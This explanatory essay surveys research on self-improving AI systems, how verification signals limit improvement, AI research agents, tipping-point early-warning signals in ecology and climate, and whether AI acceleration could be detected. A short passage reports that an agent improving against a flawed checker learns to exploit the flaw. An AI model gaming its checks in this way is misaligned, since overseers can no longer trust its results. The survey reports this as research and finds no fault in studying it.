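The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. In each round, an agent from a growing archive examined its test results, proposed an improvement and wrote a new version of itself. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The average gain per round was about 0.4 percentage points on SWE-bench and 0.2 on Polyglot. Progress was uneven, and on SWE-bench, scores in the lineage that led to the best agent fell at rounds 4 and 56.

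For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits. Scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The better agents were therefore also better at making improvements. This is direct evidence of positive feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback was strong enough for progress to accelerate.

In another comparison, they discarded the archive and always edited the latest working version. A bad edit then made later improvements harder, whereas with the archive the search could go back to an older agent and continue from there. Without the archive, identical loops might therefore reach different outcomes if one made a bad edit, as in a system with several stable states, but showing this would take many repeated runs.

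The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished agent, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% in the original agent. The improved design carried over, but the 9.5-point gain over the finished agent's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a new model, which the loop could not produce. If progress in such a loop flattens, that is weak evidence about progress at a company that also trains new models.

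A fixed benchmark has a similar limitation, because scores cannot pass 100% and even a very strong loop must eventually appear to level off. Noise also hides the trend over short periods. Near a score of 50%, a test of 200 tasks has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, nearly ten times the average gain per round on SWE-bench. The 80 rounds establish a large total gain, but not whether a longer run would keep improving.

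More recent systems change how the search selects agents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the tests along with the agents so the tests don't become too easy.

A-Evolve-Training changed the model's weights as well. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. This is much closer to what an AI company does. But people chose the goal, and the system went through only four rounds, which is too few to tell whether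 each round made the next one easier.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes reporting what a self-improvement loop imported from outside as well as what it amplified. The Darwin Gödel Machine imported its language model, tests and search procedure. A whole research system would have to improve all of these and also pay for its chips.

### The signal that checks the work

Chen and colleagues rank, by reliability, the signals a self-improvement loop can use to check whether a change is an improvement. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by running code against tests, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. Across the papers they surveyed, self-improvement was stronger where the signal was more reliable. They call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". The subject matter may explain some of the pattern, since mathematics and programming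 have the best checkers and might be easier to improve at for other reasons.

The Mirror Loop experiment offers more direct evidence. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

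A checker can also set the level at which improvement stops. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes an image model that started with 500 handwritten digits and was repeatedly retrained on its own output after a checker had filtered it. After 40 rounds, its images looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full dataset. In the paper's theory, however, the checker's knowledge determines where the model ends up. A stricter checker changes how quickly the model reaches that point, but a biased checker produces a biased final model.

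*Veritas* (2026) makes the same point about agents: an agent that repeatedly improves against a flawed checker learns to exploit the flaw. The AI-written checkers it tested mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. That wastes work but is less dangerous than accepting wrong solutions, which the next round would build on.

Training can be unstable even when the reward signal is correct. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a model learned to program from a genuine pass-or-fail reward, and its success rate climbed and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to nearly zero. The collapse was more abrupt than the slow narrowing in the bell-curve example, and it came from the training process itself.

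A-Evolve-Training avoided a different failure, that of continuing to trust a misleading internal score. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new records while its external results did not improve. The system then began to treat a high internal score as a reason to doubt a candidate, which it could do only because it had an external result for comparison.

### Research without a score to climb

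Much research cannot be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to judge the result as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments.

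The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented machines. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

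AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. Using criticism was at least as much of a bottleneck here as getting it. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

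A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in similar ways. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, although it found a realistic dataset that the earlier agent had mostly done without.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written the papers. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, and acknowledges that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Its twelve collaborators had given a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better, so failure was expected but not certain. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model, and it planned follow-ups with Fable 5 and Opus 5. The scores describe the agents of mid-2026 and will soon be out of date.

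*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a later test that leaves even the choice of question to the agent. The researchers froze the system and registered their plan before the counted runs, then asked AI reviewers from other model families to judge the papers without access to the code or data. This is a weaker check. Chen and colleagues cite another study in which AI-written papers looked much better to automated reviewers who saw only the text than to reviewers who could inspect the work behind it.

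Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from raising well-defined scores, as A-Evolve-Training did, a company's loop could speed up greatly while its agents still failed at questions like these.

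## Early-warning signals in ecosystems and climate

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs of an approaching fold by studying how a system recovers from small disturbances while it is still in its old state. They usually have only one lake or ocean to study, and they want to find its tipping point without crossing it. A researcher with a small AI loop can instead restart it as often as necessary to find out whether it has two stable states.

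### Why recovery slows near a fold

Let y be a system's distance from a stable state. When y is small, the pull back towards that state is proportional to y, so

dy/dt = −λy

Here λ is the recovery rate, which in the fold model is the loss rate minus the feedback gain. It is unrelated to the λ in the growth models. After time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the disturbance remains. As before, the gain is below the loss rate at the stable state and above it at the threshold. The two rates are therefore equal at the fold, where the stable state and the threshold meet, so λ is zero there.

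Nobody needs to disturb a lake on purpose to see this, because weather does so all the time. Suppose that random shocks add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery shrinks every deviation at the rate λ, and therefore shrinks the variance, which depends on the square of the deviation, at the rate 2λ. The two effects balance when

variance = σ²/(2λ).

After a time step Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of the present deviation remains, and the rest of the new deviation comes from shocks independent of it. The correlation between successive measurements, called autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−λΔt). As λ falls, both the variance and the autocorrelation rise.

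In the fold model with g = 1, the upper state's recovery rate is d√(1 − 4d²), where d is the damping. The table shows what happens as d rises towards the fold at 0.50.

| Damping d | Upper state | Threshold | Recovery rate | Variance compared with d = 0.40 | Correlation over one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.8 times | 0.87 |
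| 0.495 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 3.4 times | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | No limit | 1 |

At d = 0.45, halfway to the fold, the recovery rate has fallen by only 18%, so most of the decline comes late. The system may also jump before the strongest signals appear. If σ is 0.1, the threshold is ten standard deviations from the upper state at d = 0.40, three at 0.48 and one at 0.495. By then an ordinary fluctuation could carry the system across it, so an observer might never see the variance more than double or triple.

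Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought this idea to a wide audience in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). They argued that slowing down doesn't depend on a system's details, so the same indicators might work for lakes, epileptic seizures and financial markets, even where nobody understands the mechanism well enough to calculate the threshold.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that the variance divided by the correlation time, 1/λ, is always σ²/2, where σ is the strength of the shocks. If σ stays constant, variance and autocorrelation must therefore rise together as a fold approaches. A rise in variance alone may only mean that the shocks have become stronger. A rise in autocorrelation alone fits an approaching fold only if the shocks weaken at exactly the rate that keeps the variance constant.

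### Yeast, a lake and the ancient climate

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) reports the cleanest test, which used yeast. Yeast cells digest sucrose outside their walls and benefit from the sugar their neighbours digest, so sparse populations grow more slowly than moderately dense ones. Every day, the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest. Keeping one part in 750 is a dilution factor of 750, and raising this factor works like raising the death rate, d in the fold model.

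Dai and colleagues started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors, which let them map the stable state and the threshold directly. At factors from 500 to 1,600, a population either settled at a steady density or died out, depending on its starting density. At higher factors, every population collapsed.

They then tracked at least 46 settled populations for five days at each of several dilution factors. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and the correlation time grew from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are and which other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, showed no trend. A day in salty water killed off populations near the fold, while those further away recovered.

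This is strong evidence that slowing down happens before a real fold, but weaker evidence that anyone could forecast one. Conditions were constant during each measurement, and the statistics came from dozens of copies of the system, whereas a forecaster usually has a single system whose conditions are changing.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) came closer to that situation with an experiment on a whole lake. Small fish that eat plankton dominated the lake. Over two summers, the researchers added 42 largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to the 39 adults already there. They compared the lake with a neighbouring one where bass were already dominant. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes for three summers.

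In 2009 and early 2010, the variance of chlorophyll in the altered lake was at times far higher than in the other lake, and its recovery rate was at times close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues date these signals to more than a year before the change in the food web was complete. But the change was already under way by then, since more than a thousand young bass had hatched in 2009. The experiment didn't test whether removing the bass at that point would have restored the old food web. The researchers also collected unusually good data and pushed the lake slowly to give the signals their best chance. Most of the signals performed poorly in the nine long-term lake records described at the start, where nobody had arranged such conditions.

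The earliest evidence for the climate came from *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008), which examined eight abrupt shifts recorded in ice and sediment, including the end of the last glaciation and the change of North Africa from savanna to desert. Autocorrelation rose before all eight. Dakos and colleagues put the probability of finding the whole set of trends by chance at 0.003, but accept that about half of the individual trends may have arisen by chance. The trend was convincing in the three records with more than 450 data points. The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced nearly a century apart.

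Ditlevsen and Johnsen objected that autocorrelation had risen in some of these cases without a matching rise in variance. They then used a detailed ice core to study other events, the repeated sudden warmings of Greenland during the last ice age. Neither indicator rose significantly before the warmings. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state to the other, which would make such jumps almost impossible to predict.

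### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps the water sink, and the sinking keeps salty water flowing north. Meltwater from ice dilutes the salt, and in many models enough fresh water makes the circulation collapse.

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, adjusted for global warming, as a stand-in for direct measurements of the circulation, which have been continuous only since 2004. Variance and autocorrelation, measured in 50-year windows, rose above their earlier range in about 1970 and stayed there. The researchers fitted the equation for a fold to the data, assuming that conditions were approaching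 the fold at a constant speed. Their preprint put the most likely date of collapse at 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128.

That interval is based on the assumptions that a fold exists and that the temperatures track the circulation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged a full collapse this century unlikely. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, a paper from June 2026, reports that none of the latest generation of models the panel reviewed showed an abrupt collapse before 2100, but that the panel no longer had high confidence in that finding.

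Even if the assumptions hold, the useful warning period is short. In simulations that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted to the data, conditions take 110 years to reach the fold. With a 50-year window, the rise in variance first becomes detectable about 47 years before the fold. From about 16 years before the fold, a chance collapse is likely to happen before another 50 years of data can be collected.

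Climate models suggest the wait for a clear signal could be much longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a complex model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that it would take 29 to 67 years of direct measurements just to establish that the circulation is weakening.

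*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulates a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) in a complex climate model and finds that the usual statistical indicators depend on the period analysed. It proposes instead a signal tied to the physics of the collapse, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is heading towards collapse. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a tipping point is approaching.

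van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found a more visible precursor in a detailed ocean simulation. The Gulf Stream drifted north and then jumped 219 kilometres within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward trend since 1993. The researchers treat this as indirect evidence that the real circulation is weakening, which is a more modest claim than that it will collapse.

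*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) is the most thorough recent criticism. In several models, the strength of the circulation shows no early-warning signal before it collapses, so even a good proxy for strength may be the wrong thing to measure. In the real ocean, variability has risen in some places and fallen in others nearby. In some models, the circulation can also stop in only part of the North Atlantic, and critical slowing down doesn't indicate whether a partial or a full collapse is coming. Lohmann considers the current evidence from these signals highly uncertain. The signals give some reason to worry about the circulation, especially alongside the physical evidence, but they don't justify much confidence in any particular date for a collapse.

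### When a shift comes without warning

A large enough shock can end a stable state that is far from a fold. In the fold model at d = 0.40, the recovery rate stays at 0.24, well above zero, until a shock pushes x below the threshold. A run of small shocks in the same direction can have the same effect, as Ditlevsen and Johnsen suspect happened in Greenland. Slowing down reflects how strongly the system returns from small disturbances, so it gives no warning of a large one.

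Conditions can also change too fast for the system to keep up. Lohmann simulated 10,000 copies of a system driven quickly through a fold. The variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after conditions had passed the point where the stable state vanished. The signal would have been even weaker for someone observing a single copy, because they would have had to estimate both the trend and the fluctuations from the same short record. A system that responds slowly may still be in its old state, though, so quickly reversing the conditions can sometimes keep it there.

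Short records are a related problem. A formula by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gives the record length needed to detect a rise in variance reliably at 95% confidence. For the fold model, that length is about 420 time units at d = 0.48 and 210 at d = 0.495, or roughly 100 and 50 times the original recovery time of 4.2 units. In both cases, d has to stay almost constant throughout the record. A few years of data might be enough for a lake, where algae recover within days or weeks, but the deep ocean takes centuries to respond and would need a far longer record.

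Some systems recover from shocks faster before they shift. If a valley in the landscape picture becomes half as wide but stays just as deep, its sides get steeper, so the ball returns four times as fast and the variance falls to a quarter. But the ball is also closer to the ridge. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) show in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* that random shocks then drive it out four times as soon. They simulated a species that loses territory to a competitor and cannot survive below a certain number. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, which an observer looking for slowing down would take as growing stability, but all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed.

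The fold model itself can jump without warning. At its lower state, x = 0, the feedback gain is zero for any g, because the feedback term is proportional to x² when x is small. The recovery rate there is therefore d. With d = 0.4, a small disturbance halves in about 1.7 time units whether g is 1 or 10. The variance and autocorrelation of x near zero also stay the same as g rises. But the threshold falls from 0.5 at g = 1 to 0.21 at g = 2 and 0.04 at g = 10, so a smaller push is enough to send x to the high state.

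The constant inflow of 0.02 used earlier changes this by moving the lower state slightly above zero, where the gain does grow with g. The recovery rate there falls from about 0.28 at g = 1 to 0.20 at g = 1.5 and 0.04 at g = 2, just before the fold at 2.02. A term so small that a modeller might leave it out can therefore determine whether there is any warning before an upward jump.

### When a warning comes without a shift

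Recovery can slow to zero at a transition without a jump. In the earlier version of the model with feedback x/(1 + x), where x declines smoothly to zero, the recovery rate at d = 0.4 is 0.24, the same as in the fold model, and it falls to zero as d approaches 1. Scheffer and colleagues recognised that their indicators respond to a broad class of thresholds, including ones without hysteresis. Genuine slowing down is therefore not enough to show that a system has two stable states.

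Other false alarms involve no threshold. Variance can rise because the shocks get stronger or the instruments change. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce the signals and never undergo a critical transition.

Choosing cases because they collapsed can also produce false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations whose births follow the same kind of curve as the feedback in the fold model. They kept all conditions constant, so no fold was approaching. By chance, 266 of the populations collapsed anyway, and in many of these the variance and autocorrelation had risen beforehand. A population that drifts to the threshold by chance has to take many steps in the same direction, and those steps look like slowing down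 if they make up enough of the data just before the collapse.

Anyone who tests the signals only on systems known to have collapsed will count such cases as successes. This problem affects the ancient climate records, which Dakos and colleagues chose because a shift had occurred. Experiments on many copies of a system avoid it because they include the copies that survived. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) found that any unusually large excursion can mislead in the same way, even if the system later returns to its usual state.

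The underlying mistake is to confuse how often a collapse follows a signal with how often a signal precedes a collapse. Suppose that 2% of the lakes in a region are near a fold, and that an indicator gives a warning for 80% of those lakes and 10% of the others. Only about 14% of the lakes with a warning would be near a fold. If other evidence had already raised the chance that a particular lake was near a fold to 50%, the same warning would raise it to 89%.

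That initial chance may well be low. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed detectable thresholds. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review from August 2026, still calls rising variance and autocorrelation universal signatures of an approaching tipping point. The theory supports that claim only for systems that drift slowly towards certain kinds of bifurcation.

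### Conditions for a new application

Lohmann describes a catch-22. The signals were attractive because they seemed to work without a detailed model, but working out what a signal means usually takes one. Lohmann's remedy is to use them as one line of evidence, on quantities chosen for their link to the suspected feedback. Together with the tests and failures above, this suggests what anyone who wants to use the signals in a new field needs to establish:

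1. The system stays close to a stable state and returns to it after small disturbances. Without a restoring force there is no recovery rate to measure.
2. Independent evidence points to a feedback that could end that state, and the recovery rate falls to zero as the end approaches. The fold model's lower state at zero fails this test.
3. Conditions change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover.
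4. The measured quantity is one in which the slowing down actually appears.
5. The record covers many recovery times, probably dozens at least, with frequent measurements and unchanged methods.
6. The disturbances are small and keep roughly the same strength, or someone measures them separately. Deliberate small disturbances are better still, because they reveal the recovery rate directly.
7. Variance and autocorrelation rise together, and by more than in a comparable system that is not under pressure.
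8. Researchers know the rate of false alarms from cases they selected without regard to the outcome.
9. The warning leaves enough time to act, and there is some way to tell what state would follow.

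## Whether AI development could give similar warnings

The nearest counterpart in AI research to a lake's recovery rate is the speed at which a small lead fades. Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. In Burtsev's model this lead shrinks if the reproduction number, R, is below 1. When R is close to 1, the lead fades at a rate of about

vσ(1 − R)/(1 + vσRτ).

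Here v is the speed at which capability rises and σ is how much harder research gets with each unit of capability, so vσ is how much harder it gets each year. With no feedback, R is 0 and the lead fades at the rate vσ, because the laboratory has already used up some of the easier ideas. Feedback offsets a share R of that loss. An improvement takes a time τ to help later research, and this delay slows the fading slightly because the feedback reflects an earlier, larger lead. At R = 1 the rate at which the lead fades is zero, as a lake's recovery rate is at a fold.

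### How long a disturbance lasts

The table gives the half-life of a small lead or setback when τ is half a year. The same effort achieves 18% less progress each year than the year before in the first column of results, where vσ is 0.2 a year, and two-thirds less in the second, where it is 1.1. The higher value fits the pattern Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which research effort and software efficiency both triple each year.

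| Reproduction number | Half-life if vσ = 0.2 | Half-life if vσ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.5 | 7.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.75 | 15 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 38 years | 9.5 years |

Detecting a change in a recovery rate takes dozens of recovery times. Even with the higher vσ and a reproduction number of 0.5, detection needs more than half a century of data, but METR's comparison of Anthropic's pace only begins in March 2024.

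AI development could also reach the threshold long before a single disturbance had faded. In Burtsev's scenario with a feedback gain of 3, the reproduction number rises from 0.75 to 1 in a little under three years, while a disturbance at the start has a half-life of about 34 years. The formula would be of little use there because it assumes that conditions change slowly compared with how fast disturbances fade.

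Amplification starts very slowly when the reproduction number passes the threshold of 1. With vσ at 0.2 and a reproduction number of 1.1, a small lead takes about 38 years to double. Burtsev notes that a process that has just crossed this threshold may be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. So even a perfect measurement of the recovery rate would warn of slow amplification, not of a jump to another stable state.

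More basically, the lake stays near one level of murkiness, while AI capability keeps rising, so a disturbance has to be measured from a path that nobody observes. An analyst who fits a straight trend to progress that curves upwards will find long runs of deviations in the same direction, which look just like slow recovery. Tracking the gap between two laboratories avoids fitting a trend, but that gap also closes when one copies the other.

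### Testing whether discoveries arrive faster

Another approach is to look for acceleration directly. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who records when each improvement to AI software arrives. The observer must decide whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means steady exponential growth, or whether each one raises the rate by the same percentage, which leads to a blow-up.

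Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the rate after each improvement. After k improvements, the two explanations predict rates that differ by a factor of roughly 1 + kℓ, and the next waiting time adds evidence in proportion to (kℓ)². Over n improvements, the evidence grows in proportion to ℓ²n³. A reliable decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n has to grow in proportion to 1/ℓ^(2/3). If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error either way, then for small ℓ

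n ≈ 3.19/ℓ^(2/3).

Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. If each improvement speeds up progress by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements to decide, but by then the rate will have risen only half as far on a logarithmic scale. Many small improvements therefore give earlier warning than a few large ones. The table uses the same illustrative growth rates as the earlier blow-up calculations.

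| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | 5–95% range of months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

By the time the observer decides, improvements are arriving about 1.7 times as fast as at the start if each one makes the software 1% better. If each one makes it twice as good, they are arriving about 11 times as fast, and the software is already 512 times better.

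A government might need longer than this to respond. Suppose each improvement is a doubling and a response takes twelve months to prepare. To be 95% sure of finishing in time, the government has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In the illustration that wait is only 4.5 months at the beginning, so a government that wanted to be this sure would have to start before there was any acceleration to detect.

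All these figures assume an ideal observer who sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives. The observer also knows the original rate, how much each improvement would raise it, and that any acceleration began with the first observation. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 1% case, that would cut the remaining time from about 10 months to 7.5.

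Not knowing ℓ is a bigger problem. For any number of recorded improvements, some acceleration is too slow to distinguish from steady growth. A regulator would also want to repeat the test after every improvement, which produces more false alarms and so requires a stricter rule.

Real observers see papers, experiments and product releases, and often can't tell which matter. OpenAI, for instance, counted 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Li and colleagues point out that this is an operational figure, not an estimate of research labour.

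The test also leaves out a third explanation, a loop below the threshold whose pace rises and then levels off. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, which exceeds the 1.7-fold increase at which the ideal observer decides in the 1% case. This does not show that a blow-up is under way, because the ideal observer never had to consider a pace that levels off.

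### What a growth rate cannot settle

Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would be finite on every date, even though a rising growth rate always leads to a blow-up in the standard model.

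Two equations can match at one level of capability, A, even though only one of them leads to blow-up, where A becomes infinite in finite time. In the standard model with ε = 0.39, a 1% increase in A always raises dA/dt by 1.39%, and A blows up. If instead dA/dt = A log A, there is no blow-up, but a 1% increase in A still raises dA/dt by 1.39% when A is 13. This percentage falls to 1.14% by the time A reaches 1,000. An observer would have to track it across a wide range of capability to see the difference, and noisy data could easily hide it.

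Ord still counts a figure above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests watching how it changes and how far the time round the loop can fall. He proposes that leading companies report that time, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage when it learns from tasks with checkable answers. These reports would help show how fast the loop could run, but not how much each trip round it achieves.

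The choice of capability measure also matters. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, behaves somewhat like the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 0.04 fatal mistakes per hour of work, and that this rate falls by 0.01 every year. Its time horizon rises from 17 hours to 23, 35 and 69, and becomes infinite after four years. The graph looks like an explosion, but the error rate fell steadily, and the model has only stopped making fatal mistakes on one kind of task.

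Such a model could still be poor at learning on the job or at coming up with original ideas. Ord adds that a time horizon measures duration, not speed, so even an infinite one gives little reason to expect the loop to run faster.

### A claim that collapse comes without warning

Truong and Truong (2025) claim in *Entropy Collapse* that slowing recovery cannot give a warning in AI systems that train on their own output. They argue that the variety of a model's output collapses suddenly, while its variance and recovery time "remain finite" up to the threshold. If so, a company monitoring these usual signals could miss the approaching collapse.

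Suppose, in their model, that a system has 50 equally likely outputs. Each successor trains on a mixture of the previous system's outputs and fresh data spread evenly over all 50. Each system generates its outputs at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely outputs slightly more likely. If one output becomes slightly too common, each round multiplies the excess by (1 − β)/0.9, where β is the share of fresh data.

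When β is 30%, the excess halves in about 3 rounds. Halving takes 6 rounds at 20%, 31 at 12%, and 62 at 11%. At 10% the multiplier is 1, so the excess never shrinks. Recovery therefore slows near the threshold, as it does near a fold. The multiplier appears in Truong and Truong's proof of where the threshold lies.

Just below 10% fresh data, the even mixture jumps to one in which a single output has a probability of about 78%. Recovery can slow before a jump, as it does in a lake approaching a fold bifurcation, although Truong and Truong treat slowing down as a feature of gradual transitions only.

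Solving the model's equations for this example gives two stable states, one varied and one collapsed, when fresh data make up between 10% and about 21% of the total. A large enough disturbance could therefore cause a collapse anywhere in that range without warning. Raising the share of fresh data above 21% in this example removes the collapsed state and brings the variety back, contrary to Truong and Truong's claim that late remedies fail.

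In tests, a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with a vocabulary of 50 symbols showed the jump and the hysteresis, with the threshold about 15% higher than predicted. This is useful evidence that a self-training loop can have two stable states, which most experiments on model collapse don't test. The tests also measured the time to collapse beyond the threshold, but not how the network recovered from small disturbances before reaching it.

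It is also unclear how far the equations apply to real language models. They assume that each successor learns the previous output perfectly. Under this assumption, nothing would ever change at a temperature of 1 with no fresh data, whereas the bell-curve loop described earlier steadily loses variety because every sample is finite. Real text is also far from evenly spread over all possible outputs.

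### Sudden gains during training

Neural networks sometimes acquire an ability abruptly while they train. In the best-known case, called grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Researchers can rerun training as often as they like, so these abrupt changes are a good place to look for slowing down.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) comes closest to finding it. In its simple model, the memorising and generalising solutions exchange stability at a critical value of one parameter. Near that value, training can linger for an arbitrarily long time around a solution that is almost stable. This explains the delay before grokking, but the parameter stays fixed throughout each run, so the network doesn't drift towards the critical point as it learns. A researcher watching one run therefore couldn't tell when the delay would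 end.

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found slowing down in text written by a partly trained model. From around the hundredth training step, and at intermediate temperatures, the text took longer to settle into a steady mix of word types. This is recovery across successive words in the text, not across training steps.

Fluctuations have been a poor guide to timing so far. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), the variance in the length of a model's solutions peaked just as its accuracy rose sharply, so a variance-based alarm would have gone off during the gain. A small model in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) briefly made more errors as it reorganised. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that models scored below chance on multiple-choice tests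 before an ability appeared, but a direct test of whether this dip helps cause the gain was inconclusive.

Signals based on a known mechanism have done better. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), when a network gains an ability depends on its random starting values. It gains the ability when it learns particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. Copying those patterns into an earlier version of the network could make the ability appear sooner, which is good evidence that the patterns were the bottleneck.

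*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used such a mechanism to forecast when models would gain an ability. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values, and recorded when each formed a component that looks at the previous word. This component is a building block for the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in a text. Its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability, and the median warning was about 15% of the training run.

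Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful in itself. The alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where the full ability could not develop. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Howe notes that earlier work had not scored warning indicators as forecasts, with a lead time and a controlled rate of false alarms.

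That criticism seems to apply to *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026). Its signal comes from the shape of the surface that relates a network's internal settings to its errors. On a language task, the signal appeared before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest runs, it appeared when 2.6% of the time before grokking had passed. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so there was almost no opportunity for a false alarm.

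None of these experiments disturbs a network during training and measures whether it recovers more slowly as a sudden gain approaches. A researcher could do this by copying a network at many points in training, slightly altering each copy, and tracking how long the difference lasts. The test would also have to include runs that never make the gain. A positive result would help predict when one network learns one skill, which is much narrower than predicting a change in the whole industry.

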